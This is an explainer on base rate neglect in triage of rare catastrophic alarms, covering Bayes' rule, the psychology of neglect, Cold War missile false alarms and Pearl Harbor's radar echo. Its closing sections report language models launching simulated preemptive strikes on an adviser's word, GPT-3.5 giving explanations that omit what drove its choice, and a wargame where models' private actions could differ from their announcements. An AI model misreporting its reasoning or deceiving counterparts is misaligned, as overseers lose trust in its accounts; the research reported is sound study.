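# Base rate neglect in AI triage of rare catastrophic signals

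## Base rates, alarms and the decision to escalate

Base rate neglect happens when a person or a machine has striking evidence of an event and gives too little weight to how rare such events are. The base rate, or prior, is the probability of the event before the new evidence, usually estimated from how often it happens in comparable cases. The error matters a great deal for catastrophes that almost never occur, such as a nuclear attack or a mass shooting, because nearly all alarms about them are false, even when the detectors are very good.

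Sorting these alarms is called triage, a term borrowed from medicine. The analyst dismisses some signals, examines others further, and escalates the rest to someone who can check them properly or act on them. That analyst may now be a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Giving a low prior its proper weight is a matter of arithmetic, but the decision to escalate also depends on the consequences of a wrong decision, so an alarm that is almost certainly false can still be worth passing on.

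### Bayes' rule in odds form

The arithmetic is Bayes' rule, the theorem that fixes how far a belief should move when evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 20 per cent, for instance, is odds of 1 to 4. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

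The posterior is the probability of the event after combining the prior and the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is real than if it is not. Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not change the odds.

An alarm's likelihood ratio is the detector's sensitivity divided by its false-alarm rate. Sensitivity is the share of real events that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set it off.

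If an event has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000,000, and a detector has a sensitivity of 99.9 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, its maker could truthfully call it 99.9 per cent accurate, yet any alarm would still be about 99.9 per cent likely to be false. The likelihood ratio is 0.999 / 0.001 = 999 and the prior odds are 1 to 999,999, so the odds after an alarm are 999 to 999,999, or about 1 to 1,001. The alarm makes the event about a thousand times more probable, but this raises its probability to only about 0.1 per cent.

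The result looks less strange when we count cases. Suppose the detector checks a billion cases, of which 1,000 are real, and a second detector of the same quality then checks every case the first one flagged.

| | Real events | Harmless cases | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| Cases with one alarm | 999 | 999,999 | about 0.1% |
| Cases with two alarms | 998 | about 1,000 | about 50% |

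The detector misses only one real event in a thousand. It also flags one harmless case in a thousand, and there are enough harmless cases to produce a million false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is the detector's precision, which doctors call positive predictive value. Precision depends as much on how common real events are as on the detector. If half the cases were real, the same detector would have a precision of 99.9 per cent. When real events are rare, almost all the possible improvement in precision comes from lowering the false-alarm rate. Perfect sensitivity would raise the likelihood ratio only from 999 to 1,000, while a false-alarm rate of one in a million would raise precision to about 50 per cent.

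A second alarm also makes the odds nearly even, since it multiplies them by 999 again. This holds only if the alarms are fully independent, so that whatever causes a false alarm in one detector doesn't affect the other. Two alarms with a shared cause may provide little more evidence than one.

### When an alarm is worth escalating

Let C be the cost of a needless escalation and L the cost of a missed event, or more exactly the loss that escalation would have prevented. If the posterior is p, dismissing the alarm costs pL on average and escalating it costs (1 − p)C. Escalation is the cheaper choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

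p > C / (C + L)

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. If a missed event is 10,000 times as bad as a needless check, the threshold is 1/10,001, or about 1 in 10,000. One alarm in the example puts the posterior near 1 in 1,000, ten times the threshold. Dismissing a thousand such alarms would miss about one real event, which is as bad as 10,000 needless checks. Escalating all of them would lead to about 999 needless checks. Someone who ignores the alarm because it is 99.9 per cent likely to be false has calculated the probability correctly but made a seriously wrong decision.

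The threshold depends on what escalation means. If it means a phone call or a second look at the data, C is small. If it means launching missiles, C includes all the harm a launch would do if the alarm were false. When a mistaken action does as much harm as a missed event, the threshold is 50 per cent, and even two independent alarms in the example leave the posterior just below it. When the mistaken action does ten times as much harm, the threshold is about 91 per cent. A posterior of 0.1 per cent can therefore be ample reason to check while being far too low to justify anything irreversible. Escalating in stages helps because a low-risk check produces new evidence, with its own likelihood ratio, before anyone has to consider a more harmful step.

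The threshold also determines how strong the evidence must be. The threshold odds are C/L, so the likelihood ratio must exceed C/L divided by the prior odds, or about 100 with a one-in-a-million prior and L = 10,000 C. An analyst who ignores the base rate in effect starts from even odds, and after the 999-to-1 alarm will believe the event is 99.9 per cent certain. This error does no damage if the only decision is whether to make a phone call, because a careful analyst would call too, but it could be ruinous if the decision is whether to launch. When the evidence is weak, the error can make even the phone call a mistake. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 5 leaves the true posterior at 5 in a million, well under the threshold, but the analyst who starts from even odds puts it at 83 per cent and escalates every such signal.

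A reviewer who has seen several hundred false alarms in a row probably looks less carefully at the next one. If so, the harm from each needless escalation grows with their number, but the formula treats that harm, C, as fixed.

### How people weigh base rates

*On the Psychology of Prediction* contains the best-known evidence that people neglect base rates. Kahneman and Tversky (1973) gave 171 people short personality sketches and asked for the probability that each man described was an engineer. They told one group that the sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The answers can be scored without knowing a sketch's likelihood ratio, because it is the same for both groups and cancels. The posterior odds in the two groups should therefore differ by a factor of (70/30) / (30/70), or 5.44, for every sketch. If a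 sketch merits 50 per cent in the first group, it merits about 84 per cent in the second. The average estimates were 50 and 55 per cent, respectively.

Participants used the base rate correctly when they knew nothing about the man in question, answering 30 per cent in one group and 70 per cent in the other. They ignored it when they read about Dick, who was 30, married, able, motivated and popular with colleagues. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that sketch to contain no information about his profession, yet the median answer was 50 per cent in both groups.

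Their explanation is that people judge probability by representativeness, or how closely a case resembles the typical member of a category. In another experiment, 114 graduate students of psychology read a sketch of Tom W., a tidy, unsociable young man with a taste for science fiction, and ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying each. More than 95 per cent ranked computer science above humanities and education, although a second group's enrolment estimates put the odds at about 3 to 1 the other way. The likelihood rankings correlated at 0.97 with a third group's rankings of how similar he was to students in each field, and at −0.65 with the estimated base rates. The students relied on the sketch even though they distrusted the kind of personality test behind it. In a follow-up study, participants told that such predictions were right only 27 per cent of the time were less confident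 than those told 55 per cent, but their rankings came no closer to the base rates.

Resemblance is an especially bad guide to catastrophes, because a false alarm by definition looks like the real thing. However, the engineer experiment used mild priors, and Kahneman and Tversky expected extreme priors to have some effect even against a vivid stereotype.

Resemblance cannot fully explain base rate neglect, because the error also occurs where no stereotype is involved. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, Bar-Hillel (1977) used a problem about a hit-and-run accident involving a cab. In the city, 85 per cent of the cabs are Blue and 15 per cent are Green. A witness says the cab was Green, and tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. The odds that it was Green are (15/85) × (80/20) = 12/17, a probability of 41 per cent. The median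 answer was 80 per cent, the same as the witness's accuracy, and only about one person in ten came near 41 per cent.

Bar-Hillel argues that people rank items of information by how relevant they seem and let the more relevant item crowd out the other. Background statistics tend to be crowded out because they do not appear to concern the case at hand. To test this, Bar-Hillel kept the numbers and changed the story. Two motors ran a pumping station, one of them had caused 85 per cent of past breakdowns, and a test device that was right four times in five pointed to the other. The base rate was now a fact about a particular motor, and the median estimate that the other motor was at fault fell to 40 per cent, close to the correct 41 per cent. Medians across all seven problems of this type ranged from 38 to 75 per cent, but the direction of the effect is clear. A note that this particular sensor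 has given 400 false alarms since January may therefore well carry more weight with an analyst than the remark that attacks are rare, even if both imply the same prior.

People also have trouble combining alarms. When two witnesses, one 80 per cent accurate and the other 70 per cent, both said that the cab was Green, 24 of 29 people answered 75 per cent, the midpoint. Independent evidence should compound, so by Bayes' rule the two testimonies together would justify 90 per cent starting from even odds, or 62 per cent with the 15 per cent base rate. In the one-in-a-million example, averaging would seriously underestimate the danger. A second, equally good independent alarm should raise the probability from 0.1 to 50 per cent, but averaging would leave it at 0.1 per cent.

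Conservatism is the tendency to update too little on evidence, and psychologists had documented it before base rate neglect became famous. In the older experiments, people judged which of two containers a sample of coloured chips came from, and their estimates were nearly always less extreme than Bayes' rule implies. Later work has not supported Bar-Hillel's dismissal of this finding as a fluke of that kind of task. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) found that people made too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence, both in laboratory experiments and in sports betting and financial markets. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 999 is strong evidence, so people may respond to it too little.

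The two errors can therefore occur together, and it helps to see how differently they act on a rare event. Give each factor in Bayes' rule an exponent:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^a × (likelihood ratio)^b

Correct reasoning has a = b = 1. Base rate neglect means that a is below 1, and conservatism means that b is below 1. In the example, lowering a alone to one half raises the posterior from 0.1 per cent to about 50 per cent. Lowering b alone to one half reduces the posterior to about 1 in 32,000, which is below the 1-in-10,000 threshold, so the analyst dismisses an alarm that should have been checked. With both at one half, the posterior is about 3 per cent. These weights are invented, but they show why a plausible-looking final number is poor evidence of sound reasoning.

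Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022) argue in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* that a single prior and a single answer can't show whether someone underweighted the prior or overweighted the evidence. They therefore had people draw a whole probability distribution for the share of red chips in a bag, before and after seeing five chips. Most participants almost completely disregarded the prior they had just drawn. They also moderately underweighted the evidence from the chips (conservatism), and the two tendencies appeared unrelated across individuals. Neglect was weaker in later experiments, in which the researchers stated the prior explicitly.

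Most of the evidence for base rate neglect comes from problems with very low base rates and accurate tests, and alarms about catastrophes are problems of this kind. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, tried a much wider range of problems and found neglect there as well, but the participants were split. One group ignored the base rate almost entirely and another accounted for it almost entirely, so a group average of moderate neglect may describe hardly anybody. Neglect also does not explain every error that professionals make with alarms. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology* tested radiologists on the output of computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on scans. The radiologists made mistakes, but they were not simply ignoring the base rate, because a statistical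 model of their answers that left it out fitted differently from one that included it.

When evidence arrives piece by piece, the posterior after one alarm becomes the prior for the next, so base rate neglect can recur at each update. In experiments with coloured beads, *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* found that this neglect appears partly as a recency bias, with too much weight on the latest item. Someone monitoring a series of signals could therefore overlook a long quiet history because of the latest signal.

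### What a language model returns in triage

Language models may or may not neglect base rates as people do, since they are trained on human writing that contains both the correct solution to the cab problem and many wrong ones. In triage, a model typically receives evidence such as a sensor reading, a log file and a field report, and returns a label, a probability or a recommendation. Base rate neglect can affect any of these outputs, and it is easier to detect in some than in others.

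A model may assign a label such as "credible threat" without using an explicit prior. If it picks the category that the evidence most resembles, it neglects the base rate, as the graduate students did with Tom W. The label also depends on a cut-off, and often nobody has written down where it lies or what consequences of false alarms and missed threats would justify it.

A probability is easier to check, both for calibration and for discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given 1 per cent happen 1 time in 100. Discrimination is how well the scores rank real cases above harmless ones, regardless of their exact values. A model can be very good at one and very poor at the other. Suppose that developers test a model on a collection in which half the cases are real, and its probabilities match the outcomes. They then deploy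 it on a stream in which one case in a million is real, and its scores do not adjust. With evidence as strong as the alarm in the example, cases that it scores at 99.9 per cent will be real about 0.1 per cent of the time, although it still ranks cases as well as before. This error does not matter to a team that uses the scores only to choose which hundred alerts to read first, but it will mislead a team that compares them with an escalation threshold. Calibration is also hard to verify for probabilities well below 1 per cent, because it takes a huge number of cases to see any real events, and some of the scoring rules used to grade forecasts barely distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million.

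A recommendation is the hardest output to interpret because it depends on both the posterior probability and the consequences of escalating or not. A model may recommend escalation because it ignored the base rate and thinks the event is nearly certain, or because it put the probability at 0.1 per cent and correctly judged that a check would take little effort. To distinguish these cases, a tester can hold the evidence fixed and change the base rate, as Kahneman and Tversky did in their study of engineers and lawyers, or hold the probability fixed and change the consequences, and then see which change alters the recommendation.

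Even a model that reasons flawlessly needs the right prior. An unprecedented event may have no past frequency to use. When frequencies are available, it is easy to use the wrong one, because an alert often reaches the model only after another detector has gone off. If that detector is the one in the example, the right prior is its precision, 0.1 per cent, which already accounts for the alarm. If the model instead starts from one in a million and ignores the alarm, its estimate will be a thousand times too low. If it starts from 0.1 per cent and counts the alarm again, its estimate will rise to 50 per cent.

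## Missile warnings that were false, and a radar warning that was true

No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so every warning of one has been false. The officers who received those warnings had no past attack to compare them with, and only minutes to decide. Declassified American records describe in some detail how officers reasoned in 1979 and 1980. There is less evidence on the two best-known alarms in Moscow, in 1983 and 1995, and much of it comes from interviews and later reporting.

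### How the American system sorted its warnings

The United States watched for missiles with infrared satellites, which detected the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars, which tracked the missile itself. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, analysed the data and sent its results to three other command posts: the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, a reserve centre in Maryland, and the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. All four also received some of the satellite and radar data directly.

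When an unusual signal appeared, duty officers first held a conference call known as a "missile display conference". If a threat seemed possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 3,703 routine display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 and 147 about possible threats to North America. There were four threat assessment conferences in those eighteen months, and there had never been a missile attack conference.

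These counts give only a rough base rate. None of the 147 possible threats was an attack, but at the 95 per cent confidence level, up to 2 per cent of such threats could still be real. A lower prior had to come from a judgement about Soviet intentions. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), an attack out of the blue was a remote possibility because war was more likely to grow out of a political confrontation, but Washington planned for it anyway.

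Officers also asked whether a signal made sense as part of an attack. William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined some of these calls and wrote notes on them. In June 1978 an alarm came from one of the last radars in the warning sequence. Odom (1978) wrote in *Daily Report Item* that this made an attack very unlikely from the beginning. A real attack would have set off other sensors first. The call ended after seven minutes, when NORAD found a computer mistake.

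At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast reported that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defence secretary, but did not, because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing. The radar had detected a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" with four or five minutes left. A few weeks earlier, another radar had reported a track with high confidence, and the report was correct because the radar was following a real object, which was falling out of orbit. Such confidence concerns whether the radar has detected something real, but it is easy to mistake for the posterior probability of an attack.

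### A simulated attack on the live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning system. The same picture appeared on screens at SAC and the Pentagon, so it did not look like a local glitch. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that the signatures of an all-out strike were unmistakable to operators.

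Training simulations are designed to resemble attacks, so a realistic display could not help anyone tell the two apart. Agreement between command posts could not help either, because they were all displaying the same data. Useful evidence had to come from a source the simulation did not reach. In *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Odom forwarded an explanation that Defence Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. Within a minute, staff at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected nothing, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way.

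When a working sensor detects nothing, that can be very strong evidence against an attack. If satellites and radars together would miss a 200-missile attack once in 10,000 times, the absence of any detection divides the odds of a real attack by 10,000. By Brown's account, a threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment at eight minutes after the test data appeared.

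By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without him on board. Accounts conflict on whether the nuclear forces raised their alert level. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, whereas Brown told Carter that no nuclear force had raised its alert level. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had the operational records, but he also had an interest in reassuring the president.

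Investigators never fully explained how the test data got through. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that after four months of work they could not reproduce the exact failure. Test data entered the live system as real twice more, on 5 and 6 March 1980, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). Staff recognised both errors at once because they knew tests were under way. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, records that NORAD then moved software testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million.

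### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent a message to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In early summer 1980, a failing 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the reserve centre's showed 9,000, but nobody took any alert action. The alarm on 3 June lasted about half an hour. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, gives the sequence. SAC's screen showed two missiles and then 200. Within two minutes SAC had ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Six minutes after the first display, its screen showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and soon afterwards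 220 that had supposedly already hit.

Brown wrote that the duty officers had known from the beginning that the alarm was probably false. Air Force staff gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for the doubt. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts had different numbers. In November, the command posts' numbers had matched because the false data reached every screen intact. The chip corrupted each line separately, and the resulting errors revealed the fault.

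The alert continued despite doubts about the alarm. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which Hart and Goldwater describe as a way to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level triggered further precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. SAC stood its crews down 33 minutes after the first display.

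The alarm came closer to reaching the president than the official account suggests. According to a story Brzezinski told Robert Gates, later defence secretary, Odom telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski asked for confirmation, knowing that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979 and Kimball to 3 June 1980. The June date seems to fit better, because that alarm began at about 2.26 a.m. in Washington.

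On 6 June the false missiles reappeared while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration as before, hoping to reproduce the fault. SAC started its bombers' engines again. The probability of a real attack must have been lower than on 3 June, because a known fault could now explain the warning, but SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Hart and Goldwater defend the engine starts as prudent and reversible. The escalation threshold for starting engines can be very low, because a needless start does little harm, while a bomber caught on the ground is lost.

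That argument leaves out the Soviet side. Reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and respond, setting off a chain reaction. An official would not assure them that this could not happen. If one side's precaution looks to the other like preparation for an attack, it risks much more than wasted fuel. After the June alarms, SAC changed the instruction so that under most conditions the duty officer first had to compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors. This comparison takes very little time and provides strong evidence about whether a warning is real.

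Brown also told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead anyone to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have coped with a real attack if stray, erroneous data had come first. An enemy who knew that American officers had learned to distrust confused displays might even try to cause the confusion.

### Petrov and the five missiles, September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early warning bunker south of Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. NATO was about to deploy new American missiles in Europe, and Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, note Soviet concern about a NATO military exercise planned for that autumn. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Given these tensions, Petrov could not reasonably have used the prior probability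 of an attack in a quiet year.

The computers reported that one intercontinental missile had left the United States, and later reported four more. The Sun Journal recounts that about 120 technicians and officers jumped up and looked towards Petrov's post, and that he shouted into an intercom for them to sit down and get back to work. He then judged the warning to be false.

One reason Petrov doubted the warning was the small number of missiles. He had been trained to expect a massive American first strike, since its purpose would be to destroy the Soviet ability to strike back. "When people start a war they don't start it with only five missiles," Petrov told *The Washington Post*, in a remark preserved by the National Security Archive. His argument concerns the numerator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of this particular signal in a real attack. That can be far lower than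 the probability that a real attack would produce any signal at all. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, the size of the reported attack cuts the likelihood ratio by a factor of a hundred.

A warning of only five missiles was strong evidence against a planned first strike on Soviet missile fields. It was much weaker evidence against an accidental or unauthorised launch, or a small opening strike on the Soviet leadership, which could easily involve five missiles or fewer. Petrov could treat these as improbable, but only for reasons other than the number of missiles.

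Petrov also distrusted the satellites, which were new. An unproven detector probably gives more false alarms, which increases the denominator of the likelihood ratio. In the one-in-a-million example, raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent lowers the posterior probability after one alarm from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent.

The third reason was that ground radar showed nothing. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* lists it with the other two, but it cannot have been equally strong evidence at the start. Soviet radars could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, so they would have picked them up only some minutes later. Until then, an empty radar screen was equally likely whether or not missiles were coming, a likelihood ratio of 1. It became powerful evidence as the minutes passed and the screen stayed empty. Petrov could relax only after the missiles should have landed, about 23 minutes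 after the decision.

Petrov later put the odds that the warning was real at about even and admitted he had never been sure. A 50 per cent chance would be an overwhelming reason to escalate if the generals would only have checked their other sensors. Petrov's choice makes sense if confirming the warning was likely to push the Soviet leadership towards a launch, and he believed that if he reported an attack, "nobody would have said a word against it." It is unclear how far such a report would have gone. By some accounts the system had already alerted the general staff automatically, in which case other people were judging the same signal. Russia Matters, a Harvard project, cautions that how close each of these "close calls" came is often still debated.

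According to the same account, the alarm came from a single satellite, Cosmos 1382, which had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as rocket flames.

### Why five detections were not five pieces of evidence

The five reports were not independent, because sunlight that triggers one false alarm in a satellite is likely to trigger another a minute later. If they had been independent, and each as strong as the alarm in the one-in-a-million example, an attack would have been all but certain. Two such alarms would bring the odds nearly to even, and three more would each multiply them by 999, to about a billion to one.

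The two-alarm calculation is easy to redo with a shared cause of error. Let c be the proportion of the first detector's false alarms whose cause also sets off the second. The remaining false alarms are independent, so the second detector goes off in one in a thousand of those cases. The likelihood ratio of the second alarm, given the first, is then:

0.999 / (c + (1 − c) × 0.001)

| False alarms with a shared cause (c) | Likelihood ratio of the second alarm | Posterior after both alarms |
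|---|---|---|
| None | 999 | about 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 500 | about 33% |
| 1 in 100 | about 91 | about 8% |
| 1 in 10 | about 10 | about 1% |
| Half | about 2 | about 0.2% |
| All | about 1 | about 0.1% |

If even one false alarm in a hundred has a cause that affects both detectors, the probability that a joint warning is real drops from 50 to 8 per cent. Each detector is as accurate as before, so testing them one at a time would never reveal the problem.

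Alarms after the second add little evidence. If the shared cause sets off every detection in the series, all alarms after the first can together multiply the odds by at most about 1/c. With c at one in a hundred, five alarms leave the posterior at about 9 per cent, barely above the figure for two. When one satellite looking at the same clouds sent five reports within minutes, c was probably close to 1, so the last four reports added very little. If anything, they made a planned strike less plausible, because the count should have kept rising.

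The way to lower c is to use detectors that fail for different reasons. Hart and Goldwater describe the American combination of infrared satellites and radar as a cross-check that relies on two different physical effects. Glare from a cloud, for example, doesn't produce a radar echo. But this doesn't protect against faults after the data streams meet, and in both November 1979 and June 1980 the fault was in the equipment that processed or transmitted the results.

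Participants in Bar-Hillel's experiment averaged the testimony of two witnesses when they should have treated the second as strengthening the first. Repeated warnings from a single origin carry the opposite risk, that each will be counted as new evidence when the repeats add little. A language model that sorts alerts can make this mistake when five such warnings reach it as separate lines of text, with nothing to show their common origin.

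### A research rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. A Russian early warning radar detected the large, multistage rocket climbing fast from the direction of waters where American submarines patrolled. On radar it resembled a Trident, a submarine-launched missile. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

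The Cold War was over and there was no crisis with the United States, so the prior probability of an attack was presumably much lower than in Petrov's case. But a small number of missiles is evidence against an attack only if a large attack is expected, and Russian planners feared that an attack might open with a single warhead exploded high in the atmosphere to blind their radars. A lone rocket from the north fitted that fear fairly well, which made it in some ways more worrying than five missiles.

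A Trident fired from the Norwegian Sea could reach Moscow in about ten minutes. The important evidence was the rocket's course and whether others were following it. None were, and within minutes the track showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen, in the Arctic.

Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews. If the crews had known about the launch, they would have expected to detect a rocket like this one whether or not Russia was under attack, so the detection would have been almost no evidence of an attack. How seriously the Russian command took the alarm is still disputed, and there is no public record comparable to the American memoranda.

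### Opana, December 1941

A reasonable, harmless explanation can also be wrong. At 7.02 a.m. on 7 December 1941, two American privates at the Opana radar station, on the northern tip of Oahu, Hawaii, saw the largest echo they had ever seen, about 130 miles to the north. They telephoned the information centre, where the officer on duty was Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot with almost no experience of the post. Tyler correctly believed that American B-17 bombers were due from California that morning, and he told the privates not to worry about the echo. The echo came from the first wave of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, which had more than 180 aircraft. The first bombs fell about fifty minutes later.

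Tyler did not neglect the base rate. Nearly every aircraft that approached Oahu was friendly, and the expected bombers made an echo likely that morning with or without a raid. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability of a raid was 1 in 1,000 and that an echo was equally likely either way. The posterior probability is then still 1 in 1,000. If missing a raid is 10,000 times as bad as making a needless telephone call, the threshold for calling is about 1 in 10,000. The probability of a raid was ten times that, so Tyler should have called.

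Tyler could also have asked how many aircraft there were. The privates thought the echo came from more than fifty, but they did not tell Tyler, who had to decide how to respond. The harmless explanation was a flight of only a dozen bombers. If a dozen bombers would produce so large an echo one time in fifty, and a raid always would, the likelihood ratio is 50 and the probability of a raid rises to about 5 per cent. The count was evidence against the harmless explanation, just as the count Petrov used was evidence against an attack.

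### What the record leaves out

The nuclear alarms do not prove that experienced people can tell a false warning from a real one. According to Odom's covering papers, Brown thought the November 1979 alarm had vindicated the system because people had contained and corrected its errors. After the June 1980 alarms, *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) suggested telling the public that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data.

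The record cannot support so strong a claim because it contains no real attacks. An officer who had dismissed every nuclear missile warning without looking at the screen would have been right every time. Petrov may have reasoned much better than that, but the outcome cannot show that he did, because it would have been the same either way. We know how often duty officers rejected false alarms, but we have no data on how often they would accept a true one.

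Even for false alarms, the record is weak evidence of safety. If none of the 147 possible threats counted by Hart and Goldwater led to disaster, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is again about 2 per cent. At roughly a hundred such conferences a year, that limit would allow about two disasters a year. Nobody believes the rate was so high, but that belief rests on knowledge of the safeguards and the people involved, because the count alone can't rule it out. A failure might also have destroyed the records and killed anyone who could have studied them, so the surviving histories are the ones in which the alarms ended well.

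The timing of the false alerts may also have helped. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same alerts could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious tension between the two governments. Petrov's alarm did come at a tense time, but it is only one case.

Minor alarms are missing because, before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false indications caused by its own computers and communications equipment. Its spokesmen could only estimate that they happened two or three times a year. The public did not learn of the six-second alarm of 28 May 1980 for decades, and Petrov's alarm stayed secret until the early 1990s. People remember the Opana radar echo because bombs followed it, but nobody counted the echoes that duty officers rightly ignored.

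Language model tests built from these episodes have the same gap, because a model that answers "false alarm" every time will get all four nuclear cases right. It would fail only on a case like Opana, where the signal came from a real attack.

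## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Most simulations of nuclear crises with language models include no warning that might be false. The experiment closest to Petrov's situation was a student's thesis project on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own reading of the evidence. Petrov is a standard example of resisting this bias, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) discusses the 1983 alarm in those terms.

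### An AI adviser that contradicts the data

In the experiment, 113 people went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they read 25 warning indicators and had 105 seconds to estimate the probability of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment based on the same indicators. Participants in these groups believed it came from a language model trained on military material, but the experimenter had set its contents.

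After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One group saw an AI adviser that was roughly right all four times. Another group saw it fail badly once, when it gave a high risk score to a plainly quiet situation. In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the adviser put the chance of an attack at 67 per cent and recommended a preemptive strike. The study measured automation bias as the difference in launch rates between participants who saw this advice and a control group who saw only the indicators.

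In the control group, 8.8 per cent of people launched, compared with 31.4 per cent of those whose adviser had a clean record and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the adviser fail once. A single failure therefore removed the effect. The experimenter then ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the same survey, ten times each in all three conditions. Without advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With the reliable adviser, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of its ten runs and GPT-4 in four.

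The adviser had no information that the participants lacked, so anyone who treated its score as new evidence was counting the same indicators twice. It could still be reasonable to defer to a machine that interprets the indicators more accurately, but four successes are weak evidence that it does, because an adviser that is right half the time will get four in a row one time in sixteen.

The experiment recorded probability estimates and launch decisions separately, which can help show where the extra launches came from. GPT-3.5 tended to launch once its own estimate passed about 54 per cent, and GPT-4 and the human participants at about 61 per cent. By the threshold formula, those cut-offs imply that a mistaken strike is only 1.2 to 1.6 times as bad as a missed attack, which seems remarkably low. But the cut-offs are fairly close together, and the adviser's score raised the estimates of both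 people and models, so much of the problem was probably in the probability estimates.

GPT-3.5's explanations did not help reveal this. In five of its nine launches, the explanation omitted the adviser and described the indicators themselves as dangerous, although GPT-3.5 had never launched on the same indicators in the control condition.

The samples are small and the models are old. Four launches in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent, and the experimenter tried only one wording of the prompt. Most of the human participants had no relevant expertise, and no group received the same advice from a person, so the effect might reflect trust in advisers generally. Nobody can learn a base rate far below 1 per cent from four practice crises, so the experiment shows that probability estimates went wrong but not how much of the error was base rate neglect.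 It also didn't include a case in which the adviser was right and the indicators were misleading, so we don't know whether people who had seen the adviser fail would have dismissed a true warning.

### Threats, battlefield use and all-out war

The best-known simulation, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), used much newer models and had a different purpose. At King's College London, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose one of 30 actions, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

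Payne counted four nuclear thresholds. The model columns below give the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached the threshold, with both sides counted when a model played itself.

| Threshold | Games in which either side reached it | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
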